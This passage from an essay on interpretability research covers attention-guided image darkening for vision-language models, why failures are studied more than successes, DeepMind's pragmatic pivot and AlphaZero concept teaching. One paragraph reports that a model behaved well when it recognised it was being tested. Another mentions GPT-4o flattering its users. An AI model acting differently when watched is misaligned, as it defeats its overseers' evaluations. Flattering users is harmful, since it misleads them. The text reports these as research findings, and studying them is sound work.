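They measured how well attention locates the answer by calculating how often a randomly chosen patch in the marked area got more attention than one outside it. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 59.4 per cent in the first half of the layers and 79.5 per cent in the second half.

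This gave them an idea for a repair. Using about 100 examples, they identified the tenth of a model's layers that best located the marked areas. For a new question, they turned these layers' attention into a smooth map of the image and changed the brightness of every pixel according to

new brightness = (α + (1 − α)e) × old brightness

Here e is the value of the map, between 0 and 1, and they set α to 0.5. A pixel with a brightness of 200 stays at 200 where e is 1 and drops to 100 where e is 0. The model then answers from an image that is darker wherever it attended weakly.

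Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers could not extract attention from LLaVA-NeXT or InternVL3.5 for technical reasons, so they used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL, whose 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.4 per cent on these tasks without help. LLaVA-NeXT therefore benefited from a stronger model's hints, and its gain is not evidence of what it had "seen" itself. The four models that used their own attention still gained 5.5 points on average, so the repair also works without such hints.

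The phrase "seeing but not believing" may not describe the problem correctly. Strong attention to a line of text shows where the model is drawing information from, but the model may still have misread the line. Darkening the surroundings could help whether the model had misread the line or had read it and ignored it. A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the correct answer from the model's activity and apply it to questions the model got wrong.

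Liu and colleagues suggest that associations learned from text override the image, or that models make poor use of the information available to them. They base both suggestions on earlier research and did not test either inside the models. So their study usefully locates the failure, while the account of Haiku identifies the features responsible and describes how they interact.

### Why failures attract research

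Researchers studying a failure often have a comparison readily available. Liu and colleagues could compare a model's wrong answers with its right ones, and Lindsey and colleagues could compare the question about Karpathy with the one about Batson. To study a success, researchers usually have to create a comparison by changing the input, as they do for activation patching.

It is easy to change a name in a sentence, but hard to change a request for a computer program in a way that affects only the model's choice of algorithm. Complex successes are therefore harder to study through such comparisons. Natural failures are not perfect comparisons either, because wrong answers tend to come from harder questions. A difference between right and wrong answers may reflect the difficulty of the questions instead of the cause of the mistakes.

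Comparing versions of a model trained in different ways is a good alternative. Zhang and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning improved a model's play in visual games, and also trained a version to imitate 2,400 expert solutions for each game. Reinforcement learning improved the model's answers to simple questions about the images, but imitation did not. Researchers can look for internal changes that occur only in the version that improved.

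Failures are also attractive to study because researchers can repair them, and a higher score is easy to see and report. Liu and colleagues' 5.67-point improvement is valuable even if their explanation turns out to be wrong. When a model already does a task well, there is little to improve, so researchers have to show that they understand it by predicting something or by making the model worse in a specific way. Readers may find this less impressive, although it can be a better test of the explanation.

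Developers also have urgent reasons to study failures. According to Google DeepMind, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it tested how often the model acted against its developers' intentions. The rate had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A developer about to release a model needs that information more than an explanation of how the model writes a good essay.

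Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues more broadly that finding out how models work is of overriding importance because of the consequences of not knowing. One of his more unusual examples is that people can't judge whether AI systems are sentient. It is less clear how much regulators add to the demand for research on failures.

Complex successes also involve many parts that can do the same job. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, and Google DeepMind lists compensation between components among the main obstacles to understanding whole networks. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to avoid this by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. When fewer than 1 per cent of the weights remain active, the circuits for specific tasks are much smaller, and ablation confirms that they are necessary and sufficient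 for those tasks. But the models perform worse, and researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Redundancy makes failures harder to explain too, as the very strong interventions in Haiku suggest. But failures can also be easier to explain because one faulty step in a ten-step task may be enough to cause a wrong answer. A researcher who finds that step has explained the mistake, while explaining a right answer requires an account of all ten steps. This difference probably matters more than redundancy in making failures easier to explain, at least when a single step is at fault.

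Some researchers might also avoid explaining successes because the explanations could help others build more capable models. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives several examples of research that led to such improvements. The discovery of induction heads contributed to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studying how transformers represent token positions led to methods that helped models handle much longer texts.

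Potts presents these improvements as a reason to support interpretability, but someone worried about rapid progress in AI could see them as a reason for caution. The improvements show that the concern is plausible, but not that it has reduced research on successes. That would be hard to establish, since research that people decide not to do or publish leaves little evidence.

### Judging interpretability by practical results

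Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete explanations of neural networks. In December 2025, it announced that it had changed course, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It also argued that existing methods work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and many actions in complicated environments.

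Sparse autoencoders were a major part of this disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. They learned more when they tried to use autoencoders for specific tasks. They had expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Attempts to remove specific knowledge from a model were also disappointing.

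The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features for names a model does or doesn't recognise. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead. The Sonnet 4.5 case supports this advice, since the most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) draws the same lesson from this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

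Under the new agenda, researchers should choose a goal that would make advanced AI safer and then a proxy task, a problem in today's models that gives objective feedback on progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They can explore without a specific task, but the team tries to limit this to about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the findings.

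This favours failures, because a safety goal usually starts from something that could go wrong, but it doesn't exclude successes. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if understanding the behaviour would serve the larger goal. One of its examples is constructing inputs that should mislead a model if the researchers have understood it correctly. Inserting "@@" into text to disrupt Haiku's line breaking was a test of this kind, and it started from an explanation of how Haiku breaks lines successfully.

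Critics doubt that such a system would leave enough room for understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for using them, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of their theories. The warning is fair, but famous successes are a biased sample, because most research without a clear use does not turn out like Newton's. These examples are therefore weak evidence about how much of it to fund.

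*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more specific objection. Studying a model's internal activity takes more work than using only its inputs and outputs. If both kinds of method are judged by their scores, the interpretability research that survives will be whatever beats the simpler methods, which may not be what explains the most. Liu and colleagues' repair illustrates the risk, because its score would be the same whether or not the models had really "seen" the answer. But if nobody had compared methods on Sonnet 4.5, researchers might still assume that the more elaborate one was better. The best remedy is probably reporting both kinds of result and testing explanations on what they predict.

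Potts replied to the field's critics in August 2025, before Google DeepMind announced its new agenda. He makes much the same comparison with biology as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, and adds that biologists have not given up. He also rejects the claim that interpretability never improves models.

Potts concedes that interpretability research has done little for safety so far. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions given to the model. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Potts recommends deeper theory, more concrete improvements to models and less dependence on safety as the field's purpose, rather than more work on safety problems. These changes would all leave more room for studying successes.

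In 2026, Potts also questioned whether Google DeepMind's team had waited long enough. He noted that it had pursued complete explanations of large models for only about four years, when the goal might take 40 or even 400. He accepted that aiming for smaller practical results makes more sense if the purpose is safety. So the disagreement is largely about how soon the research has to produce useful results. Google DeepMind wants them within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI will arrive much sooner.

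### What successes can teach

Explaining a success can help researchers predict where the capability will fail. The account of Haiku's "known answer" features suggests that the model is most likely to invent facts about famous people whose work it has learned little about. Researchers could test this by asking Haiku for obscure details about many people and checking whether wrong answers increase with the strength of these features. A list of past hallucinations would not have let them predict unseen mistakes so specifically.

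People may also learn from models that outperform them. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess by having it play against itself, plays better than any human. In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players don't already use, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers took positions where one continuation was clearly better than another and looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that

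v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at each step of the two continuations. Here z⁺ is the activity for the better continuation and z⁻ the activity for the worse one, so v represents something that is more strongly present in the better plan. For example, if v is (1, 0), z⁺ is (3, 2) and z⁻ is (1, 5), the two products are 3 and 1, and the condition holds.

Many such directions would be useless for teaching, so the researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to filter out concepts that people already use.

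Four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The group was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned from examples instead of from a description of the network, so they could pick up some of what AlphaZero had learned even though nobody had explained how its network computes it.
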